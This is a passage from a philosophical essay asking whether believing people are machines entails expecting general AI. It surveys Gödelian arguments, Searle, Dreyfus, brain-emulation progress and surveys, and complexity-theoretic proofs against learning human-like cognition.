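Lucas argues that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms creates a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. Building in a procedure that adds Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, since the new machine also corresponds to a formal system and has a sentence it cannot prove. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine, so Lucas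 needs to beat only that one.

The main weakness is in the third step. Gödel proved that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To assert the sentence itself, a person must know that the system is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if a person is such a system, they cannot prove their own Gödel sentence either. Lucas needs people to have a way of knowing their own consistency that no machine has, but that is close to what he set out to prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency with Lucas in conversation before Lucas's article appeared.

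People may also be inconsistent. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every sentence. Lucas's method needs a sentence that the system can't prove, so it doesn't apply to an inconsistent one. Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

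This shows that people are not crudely inconsistent, but an inconsistency could stay hidden for a long time. Lucas himself mentions that early set theory seemed like common sense but turned out to contain a contradiction. The encyclopedia gives another example of mathematicians' fallibility, used by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in which a proof of the four-colour theorem published in 1879 went unrefuted for eleven years. Mathematicians later corrected the mistake, as Lucas would expect, but in 1885 they could not have told from their own confidence whether the proof was sound.

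Lucas might be unable to write the Gödel sentence of even a consistent machine if it was complicated enough. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that writing a Gödel sentence requires a thorough understanding of the system it is about. The system that a human mind carries out, if there is one, may be too complex for anyone to understand. In that case people could be machines and never discover which machine they were. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him, but their help wouldn't guarantee success.

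The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his 1994 version, which tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that one is a machine. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so *F* is sound. If I add to *F* the assumption that I am *F*, the resulting system, *F′*, is also sound, so I can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But *F′* cannot prove that sentence, although it is supposed to prove everything I can work out from the same assumption. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

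Penrose's argument thus requires a person to know that they are sound, which is a stronger claim than knowing that they are consistent. Chalmers argues that claiming to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, so that claim may be at fault rather than the assumption that one is a machine. Penrose replies that mathematicians make correctable errors but can distinguish them from results that are "unassailably" true. McDermott doubts that anyone can say precisely which results those are.

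In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas believes that Gödel favoured the first possibility, but the incompleteness theorem doesn't establish which is true.

Even a successful version of the Gödel argument would weaken the case for AGI less than one might expect. Lucas grants that engineers may one day build machines that reproduce any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines will outdo people at much of it. He denies only that one machine could reproduce all of it, and he calls the exception "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". A machine that could do everything except recognise its own Gödel sentence would satisfy almost any practical definition of AGI.

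Lucas also accepts that a sufficiently complicated artefact might stop being predictable and "begin to have a mind of its own". He would then say that its builders had created a mind by a new method, and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". Penrose believes that the brain relies on uncomputable physics. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. So these arguments challenge the claim that the mind is computable, but not wide mechanism.

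### Whether organisms escape formal models

Other objections start from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that no system which only runs algorithms can achieve general intelligence. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an organism with its own goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They hold that nobody could list all such uses in advance or find a rule that derives the next use from the earlier ones. On their account, an algorithm works within possibilities that someone has defined beforehand. They argue that organisms are not confined this way, because they build and maintain themselves and so have goals for which new things can be useful.

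Roli and his co-authors are probably right that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but a program doesn't need such a list. People have used a fixed alphabet of 26 letters to write books that nobody foresaw. In the same way, fixed basic operations can combine into behaviour that the programmer never considered. To rule out AGI, Roli and his co-authors would have to show that combining such operations can never produce what an organism does when it finds a new use for something.

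Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also have to answer Deutsch's argument. If a computer could calculate the physics of an organism and its surroundings, the simulated organism would use a simulated screwdriver to wedge a simulated door. They could reply that nothing in the computer really has a goal, so nothing is really useful to it. That may be true, but it is an objection to saying that the computer has a mind, and it doesn't show that the computer's output would differ from a person's.

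Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more mathematical objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that intelligence is a capacity of the human brain and body, which form a complex system. Such a system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change their behaviour, and it never settles into a pattern that one set of equations could describe. They say that computers can run only mathematical models and that nobody can adequately model such a system, so nobody can engineer its intelligence.

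This objection is strongest against predicting an individual's behaviour. Tiny errors in a model of a brain would soon grow, and the emulation would eventually say something the original would not have said. But Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. A weather model can produce a realistic year of weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Likewise, an emulation that diverged from the original person could still behave like a person.

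Landgrebe and Smith also assume that engineers have to model human intelligence before they can reproduce it. Machine learning is a counterexample to at least the simple version of this assumption. Nobody has an equation for conversation, but language models trained on a vast amount of text now converse fluently. Landgrebe and Smith argued in their book that machines would not master human language. They can reply that fluency isn't mastery, but then they need a test of mastery that stays the same as the machines improve.

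### From physical to computable

People often infer that the mind is computable because it is physical. They reason that the brain is physical, physical things obey laws, the laws are equations, and computers solve equations, so a computer could do what the brain does. They sometimes cite the Church-Turing thesis in support. Copeland describes this use of the thesis as a fallacy, because the thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules, not about physical processes in general.

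Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a principle about physics that is separate from the Church-Turing thesis. It says that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". He pointed out that the principle fails for Turing machines in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine works in discrete steps. He therefore introduced a quantum computer, which does some calculations faster but solves no new problems, since an ordinary computer can imitate it, though very slowly.

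In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says he proved universality in the 1980s from the quantum theory of computation. Such a proof is only as general as its physical assumptions. Physicists still don't know how to combine quantum mechanics with gravity, so nobody can derive universality from a complete set of physical laws.

Quantum theory by itself may also be too permissive. Its basic postulates allow a process to rotate a particle's state by any angle, including an angle whose binary digits record which Turing machines halt. Someone who could measure that angle exactly could read off answers that no Turing machine can compute. There is no evidence that such a process exists in nature.

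It is still reasonable to assume that the brain's behaviour is computable. Solving uncomputable problems exactly would require extremely precise physical quantities, and the brain is warm, wet and noisy. If random disturbances constantly blur a neuron's voltage, thought can hardly depend on that voltage's distant decimal places. But the assumption is empirical, and it does not follow from the claim that people are physical.

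The condition "given enough time and memory" can also be impossible to meet in practice. An ordinary computer has to store 2ⁿ numbers to describe a general quantum state of *n* particles with two possible states each. For 300 particles, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will emulate a brain by calculating the exact quantum state of its particles, so the second premise of Chalmers's argument depends on whether a much coarser description would be enough.

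### Worms, flies and mice

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious animal to model first, because in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between its 302 neurons. The OpenWorm project began in 2011 and set out to build a computer model of the whole worm, including its muscles and body. Progress was slower than the small number of neurons might suggest. Reese's figure of some twenty years for the project is doubtful given its start date, although other groups had tried to model the worm earlier.

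One reason is that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a modeller needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether one excites or inhibits another. It also omits chemical signals that spread outside the connections. Researchers have to record from living worms to fill these gaps. The slow progress shows that data were missing, but it is weak evidence that the worm does something no computer could reproduce.

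The fruit fly provides some evidence that a coarse description of a brain can be useful. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Researchers used the map to build a model in which every neuron is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) notes that this model partly reproduced the fly's natural feeding behaviour, but that feeding is instinctive, so the result does not show whether a model could capture what an individual fly has learned.

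Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings of about 75,000 neurons from the same animal. It's valuable to have structure and activity from one brain, but the map covers only about one five-hundredth of the mouse brain. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*. That is nearly 300 million times as many as the worm has, so a method that works for the worm might fail long before human scale.

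### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists about brain emulation between August and October 2024. They wrote to specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and to people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 responses from the first group (12% of those they reached) and 279 from the second (7%). Their invitation described the survey only as one on the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong feelings about emulation had no special reason to open it. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving brains, but the wording of the questions is published, so readers can judge them for themselves.

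The survey defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that replicates the brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. For each of three species, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The median answers were as follows.

| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
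|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Because Chalmers allows centuries for emulation, most of these neuroscientists accept something like his second premise. Only about 10% gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. But they don't expect it soon. Nearly forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, the typical participant thought an emulation of the worm was another two decades away.

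Other answers were more sceptical. Participants imagined an animal's brain preserved by an ideal chemical and freezing procedure that kept its structure intact but stopped all activity. They gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory use it to create an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median was 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells.

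That second figure is hard to reconcile with the table. At least half of the participants were 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200, yet at least half thought it no more than 62% likely that one could be made, even in theory, from a complete map and detailed recordings. Some may have assumed a different method when estimating the dates. Others may have used a looser definition of emulation, since participants complained in written comments that the term was ambiguous.

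The neuroscientists also disagreed about how much detail a copy would need. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. But a majority thought that reading a memory would require recording the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which would be far more demanding than mapping the connections. The median estimate of the probability that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories was 41%, but few estimates were near that, and the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

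*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes a small experiment that bears on this disagreement. Worms that had learned a behaviour before researchers froze them still showed it after revival, which suggests that at least some memories can survive a complete halt in brain activity. One of the article's authors conducted the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it.

The survey's standard is higher in one respect than that of Chalmers's argument, because its question was about copies that retain an individual's memories. A copy that could reason, talk and learn but had lost all memory of its original's childhood would be a failure by the survey's definition, though it might easily be as intelligent as an average human. So the probabilities of 40% and 62% are better guides to the chances of copying a particular person than to the chances of building AI from neuroscience.

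### Whether an emulation would be AI

Chalmers makes the third premise true largely by definition. For this argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. An emulation that reproduces human behaviour therefore counts as intelligent, even if Searle is right that it would understand nothing. He says systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, which seems a good reason to define intelligence this way.

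The argument does not establish whether a general AI would have experiences. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causal processes, from a simulation, which may reproduce only its outputs. It describes a dispute about whether a program on an ordinary computer could have the right internal processes for a first-person point of view, or whether this would require hardware whose components interact physically as neurons do. People on either side can accept that the program would pass every test of ability.

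Speed and skill matter more for AGI than for AI as Chalmers defines it. He treats intelligence and speed as independent, so an emulation that needed a year to produce one second of thought would count as AI, but it would be useless for almost every task that people want AGI to do. An emulation of an average person would also be average at law and probably very bad at surgery. Some definitions of AGI require a system to match skilled professionals in nearly every occupation, which would mean emulating many experts or improving on the copy. Chalmers concedes that it is unclear whether emulation can be improved on in this way, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

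### Possible, likely and soon

Even if the laws of nature allow a machine to have general intelligence, whether someone will build one depends partly on money, politics and motives. A person could accept every premise of Chalmers's argument and still expect governments to forbid the research. Chalmers acknowledges such obstacles by adding "absent defeaters" to his conclusion, and he says that considerations internal to AI can't rule them out. In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) stresses that the likelihood of superintelligence therefore depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

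Chalmers chose the phrase "within centuries" as a cautious outer limit, but Prinz takes it to mean that superintelligence isn't coming in the lifetime of anyone now alive. In 2010, Chalmers estimated that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close.

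Deutsch, who has one of the strongest arguments that AGI is possible, did not expect it soon. In 2012 he wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a later summary of one of his talks, describes AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign of its being imminent, and says that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He did allow that a single idea might be all that is missing, because humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the difference must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. This comparison is a weak guide to how hard AGI is to build, because those differences act on a brain that apes largely share, and engineers would have to reproduce the shared part too.

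Sutskever mentioned three, five or perhaps ten years in his Toronto address but stressed that the timing was uncertain. He, Deutsch and Chalmers all think, for similar reasons, that a machine could in principle match human abilities. They disagree about whether current methods will produce such a machine, and the claim that the brain is a machine doesn't help answer that question.

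## How a person can hold one belief without the other

Reese told Squirro that the dispute over AI comes down to whether people are machines. If they are, he said, somebody will one day build a mechanical person, whose capability will then double every two years. If they are not, he said, no machine will ever do what a person does.

Reese claims that a mechanical mind guarantees general AI and that general AI requires a mechanical mind. If both claims are true, the belief that people are machines and the expectation of general AI have to go together. But someone can accept the first claim and deny the second, just as rain wets the street but a street can also be wet because someone washed it. A mechanist who doubts that general AI will come rejects the first claim, and a dualist who expects it rejects the second. Both can be consistent, because each claim depends on premises Reese leaves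 out.

### What the two claims leave out

Reese's argument needs Chalmers's proviso "absent defeaters", which requires that nothing stops people from building a mechanical person. Without it, if a catastrophe killed everyone tomorrow and nobody ever built one, his reasoning would imply that people had never been machines, even though the catastrophe would have no bearing on how minds work. He also has to assume that engineers can discover a workable design and afford to build it. If the mechanical person is to be a computer program, the mind's behaviour must also be computable, and a computer must be able to calculate it fast enough to be useful.

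The phrase "a mechanical person" is also ambiguous. If people are machines, a laboratory that assembled a human being out of artificial cells would have built a mechanical person, but few would call the result AI. Its capability would not double every two years, either. That forecast assumes that the person is software running on chips that keep improving, and that faster chips make a mind more capable rather than just quicker.

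Reese's claim about what follows if people are *not* machines needs three premises: that whatever people have beyond machinery affects what they can do, that no machine could have it, and that no machine could get the same results without it. Machines often get the same results as people by other means. A dishwasher cleans plates without hands, and push-button lifts replaced lift operators regardless of whether people are machines.

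Reese offers something like the first of these premises. He told Squirro he has to think that creativity and consciousness are "wrapped up in intelligence", and that he is not convinced anyone can make them "in a fab" (a chip factory). He gave no argument for the connection, and many people doubt it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, fewer than half of the AI researchers thought subjective experience was necessary for any of the listed tasks, even therapy.

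### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He denied only that anything could think merely by running the right program. He published his argument in 1980 in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

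Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters. The book tells him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming strings are questions and the outgoing ones are answers, and the rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

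He later put the argument more formally. Programs consist of rules for manipulating symbols by their form. Minds have thoughts that are about something. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to make them about anything, so no program is enough to give a system a mind.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book, the characters and the notes Searle makes as he works. Searle himself corresponds only to a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

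This answer is not conclusive. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorised program would create a second mind in Searle's head that understands Chinese but has no access to his English-speaking thoughts. Searle's report that he understands nothing would then come from the wrong mind. Searle found this desperate, and it does sound strange, but intuitions about a case so far from anything possible are hard to trust. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single word or part of a word. A person doing one operation a second would take over six thousand years to do the same.

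Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes so that the flow of water matches the firing of the neurons. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce a mind. He left open whether engineers could build a machine with that power out of something other than nerve cells.

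Searle's argument is about understanding rather than performance. He assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't show that a program would fail at anything a person can do. Someone who accepts everything he says could still expect computers to replace every human translator without understanding a sentence. Searle therefore counts as a doubter of general AI only if general AI requires real understanding.

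### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Unlike Searle, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would fall short in what they could do. He made this case in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus thought AI could succeed only if at least one of four assumptions was true, and he accused researchers of treating these assumptions as axioms when they were untested hypotheses.

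- **Biological:** the brain processes information by means of something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus cited evidence that the timing of the pulses matters too and varies continuously. Few AI researchers still defended this assumption by the early 1970s.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. Dreyfus replied that people use explicit symbols only against a background of common sense, which they do not store as symbols.
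- **Epistemological:** it is possible to state all knowledge formally, whether or not people think in formal rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took this view. Dreyfus saw no justification for it, since so much of what people know consists of skills and attitudes.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of independent facts, which independent symbols can represent. If this is false, there is no complete list of facts to give the computer.

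Dreyfus based his account on how experts act. A beginner at chess or driving follows rules, but an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds without consulting them. Dreyfus thought that this ability depends on having goals, a body and a culture. A physicalist can agree that all three matter, since none of them is a soul. Dreyfus is a poorer example of a declared mechanist than Searle, because it is less clear that he would have called people machines. But his case shows that someone can expect general AI to fail without believing that people have a non-physical part.

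Dreyfus was right about the forecasts of his day. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 2007 Dreyfus said he had won the argument, and he had a good claim to have won it against symbolic AI, the attempt to program intelligence as explicit facts and rules. His arguments work less well against neural networks, which can learn skills that nobody has written down. A network also follows formal rules, but these are for adding and multiplying numbers and aren't about chess or traffic.

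### The argument that learning a mind would take too long

Some doubters of general AI accept that people are machines and that thinking may be computation. They object that the right program may exist but be impossible to find in any realistic amount of time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. If no algorithm does, the problem is intractable. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first would finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. An intractable problem can therefore be computable in principle but take far too long to solve in practice.

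The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop computationalism, raised a worry of this kind in 2000. When something happens, people usually see at once which of their beliefs they need to revise. A computer that had to check each belief against all the others might never finish. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies this as an argument that human-level thought *may* be intractable. He points out that the argument doesn't depend on people always solving the problem exactly. But if people use shortcuts, machines might be able to use them too.

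*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues for a stronger claim, that learning a human-like system from data is provably intractable.

1. They grant that cognition is computation. Some algorithm therefore produces human behaviour, and there is something to find.
2. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with things that people might do in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, present or future.
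3. They set a very low standard for success. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks a behaviour people might show slightly more often than chance would. Even this has to happen only with some reasonable probability.
4. They introduce an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
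5. They suppose that the engineer has a fast learning method, and they apply it to the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does. The learning method would thus solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no such method exists.

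In symbols, the standard for success is that the algorithm *A* satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, a behaviour picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, and the algorithm has to beat that by the margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

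The result also depends on an unproven assumption. Strictly, van Rooij and colleagues claim that the learning problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Experts have looked for such a method for decades without success, and nearly all computer scientists assume that none exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system that engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of making and assembling the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

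Van Rooij and colleagues still consider computationalism a useful tool for psychology. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that people can build cognition in a computer and would be able to explain it by doing so. As an early example, they quote Simon's 1957 prediction that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". They and Simon both treat thought as computation but disagree about general AI.

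### What is wrong with the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof changes where the examples come from. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe, the examples come from what people do, but in the puzzle they can come from any source that a computer can quickly sample. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the puzzle's strings, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

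Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people see have a regular structure. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic problem hard because the general class it belongs to is hard. (Finding the shortest route through many towns is another example. It is NP-hard in general, but easy if all the towns lie along one road.)

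He also argues that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a neural network that learned to do so. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

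These objections seem decisive against the proof as published. It establishes that no single method can quickly learn from every possible source of examples, and computer scientists have known for decades that some simple functions are too hard to learn. Practical methods succeed because they suit their material. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a structure that suits the way natural images are organised. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, described the theorem more cautiously in its report of a talk by van Rooij, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions.

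Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that no method could learn, such as encrypting messages with pencil and paper. If people use a secret random key once and then destroy it, no amount of data will let a machine predict the next encrypted message. But other people can't predict it either, so this failure doesn't show that the machine falls short of human intelligence. Guerzhoy accepts that a better proof might be possible in principle, but it would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

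Even a correct proof would have limits. It would cover systems that learn from examples of behaviour, whereas someone emulating a brain also has scans of its structure. It would also describe how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but not how great the difficulty is at the level of complexity people face. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that this level is already far out of reach, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

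The theorem's standard is so low that a machine able to do people's work would almost certainly meet it. The machine and people would both usually give sensible answers, which are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. If the proof were sound, it would therefore rule out learning general AI from human examples, even if the system did not resemble a person inside.

Guerzhoy also uses evolution to challenge physicalists who say that producing human-level language is intractable. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures with language. If the task is intractable for any physical process, then either an extremely improbable event occurred or the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, which didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. But they would then have to weaken their abstract's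 claim that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable, because that claim isn't limited to any one method. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers can do the same with practical resources.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general AI inevitable, and he does not claim that it can be built. The point they agree on holds even though van Rooij and colleagues' proof fails, and it is enough to defeat Reese's claim that if people are machines, a mechanical person will follow.

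Other prominent doubts about AI are also compatible with the view that the mind is a machine. Guerzhoy sorted arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose, and found that a surprisingly large number amount to claims that a model can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. He includes in this group the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language requires an internal model of the world. Landgrebe and Smith's objection from complex systems, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* likens to the arguments of Dreyfus and Penrose, doesn't rely on a soul either.

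### Dualists who can expect general AI

People who think the mind is more than a machine can still reject Reese's other claim. They can say that God or nature might give a machine whatever else people have, or that a machine could do the same work without it.

In 1950, Turing considered a religious version of the claim. It held that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing wrote that he accepted no part of this, but he answered in theological terms that it restricts God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant, though one might expect him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain fit to serve the soul's needs. The same applies to machines. Engineers who built a suitable one would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more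 than parents do when they have children, because in both cases people provide a home for a soul that God creates.

A believer can reply that God could give souls to machines but won't. This position is consistent, but it requires a belief about God's intentions that does not follow from believing that people have souls. The objection also assumes that the soul does the thinking. Someone who believes that the brain thinks and the soul survives death can expect machines to think without souls.

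Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to religion. Like other property dualists, he thinks that special laws of nature connect experience with physical systems, and in the 1990s he argued that these laws depend on a system's organisation, not its material. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to signals exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the silicon brain at the end has no experience, experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.

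Experience might have vanished all at once, but then a single neuron would have made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it might have faded slowly. Halfway through, the person would see a dull pink where they once saw bright red, yet sincerely insist that the colour was bright red. Chalmers found it hard to believe that someone whose mind was otherwise working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concluded that experience would most likely survive the operation.

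This argument rests on plausibility, and critics can dispute it. People do make mistakes about their own experience, and anyone who agrees with Penrose would deny that an ordinary computer chip could do what a neuron does. But the position is coherent, and it lets Chalmers say that experience is not physical and still expect human-level AI.

A dualist can most easily expect general AI by defining it by performance. Van Rooij and colleagues list "a system that performs cognitive tasks across all domains" and "a system that realises human-level cognition" as separate meanings of the term. OpenAI's charter uses a definition of the first kind, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A dualist who thinks that experience has no effect on behaviour can expect such systems for the same reasons as a physicalist. One who thinks that the soul does affect behaviour can still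 expect them if they also think a machine can reach the same results another way.

### The four combinations

Each combination of the two beliefs has at least one defender whose reasons are on record.

| | Expects general AI | Doubts general AI |
|---|---|---|
| People are machines | Ilya Sutskever: the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer can learn whatever a person can | van Rooij and colleagues: cognition may be computation, but learning it from data would take far too long |
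| People are more than machines | David Chalmers: experience is not physical, but a machine with the right organisation would have it | Byron Reese: creativity and consciousness belong to intelligence, and chips may never produce them |

Some of these people would be in a different row or column if the terms were defined slightly differently. Chalmers calls the brain a machine and is in the lower row only because mechanism, in its full sense, covers experience. Van Rooij and colleagues reject claims about the next few decades, so a mechanist could agree with them and still expect general AI in a later century. Searle belongs in the upper row, but his column depends on whether general AI has to understand anything.

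Reese is harder to classify than his wording suggests. He told Squirro that nobody needs to be "particularly spiritual" to deny that people are machines, and many physicalists would accept his point that no single cell is creative.

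## What researchers and the public expect of general AI

If belief in mechanism explains why people expect general AI, AI researchers should be much more confident than the public that such a machine is possible. They would not necessarily expect it sooner, since someone can be certain that AGI will come but expect it to take three hundred years. Few surveys ask separately whether AGI is possible, whether anyone will build it, and when, and most ask only for a date. Some also allow the answer "never", which, as with machine experience, can mean either that AGI is impossible or that nobody will build it.

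### Researchers who said "never"

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near his field how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 19% answered fifty years and 25% more than fifty. All the percentages it quotes from Michie add up to only 62%, so the other 38% may have said never or skipped the question.

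The highest share of "never" answers comes from AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the summer project that gave AI its name. Participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase that closely follows the original Dartmouth proposal. Of the 123 who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never" and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years.

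It is unclear who these voters were. Müller, who attended, and Bostrom list many prominent AI researchers, including all the surviving participants of the 1956 project, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, a page by a research project on the future of AI, cites the writer Luke Muehlhauser's warning that many of the voters were probably students. Muehlhauser also suspected that some of them took "every aspect" to include consciousness. If so, part of the 41% reflects opinions about whether machines can have experiences rather than what they can do.

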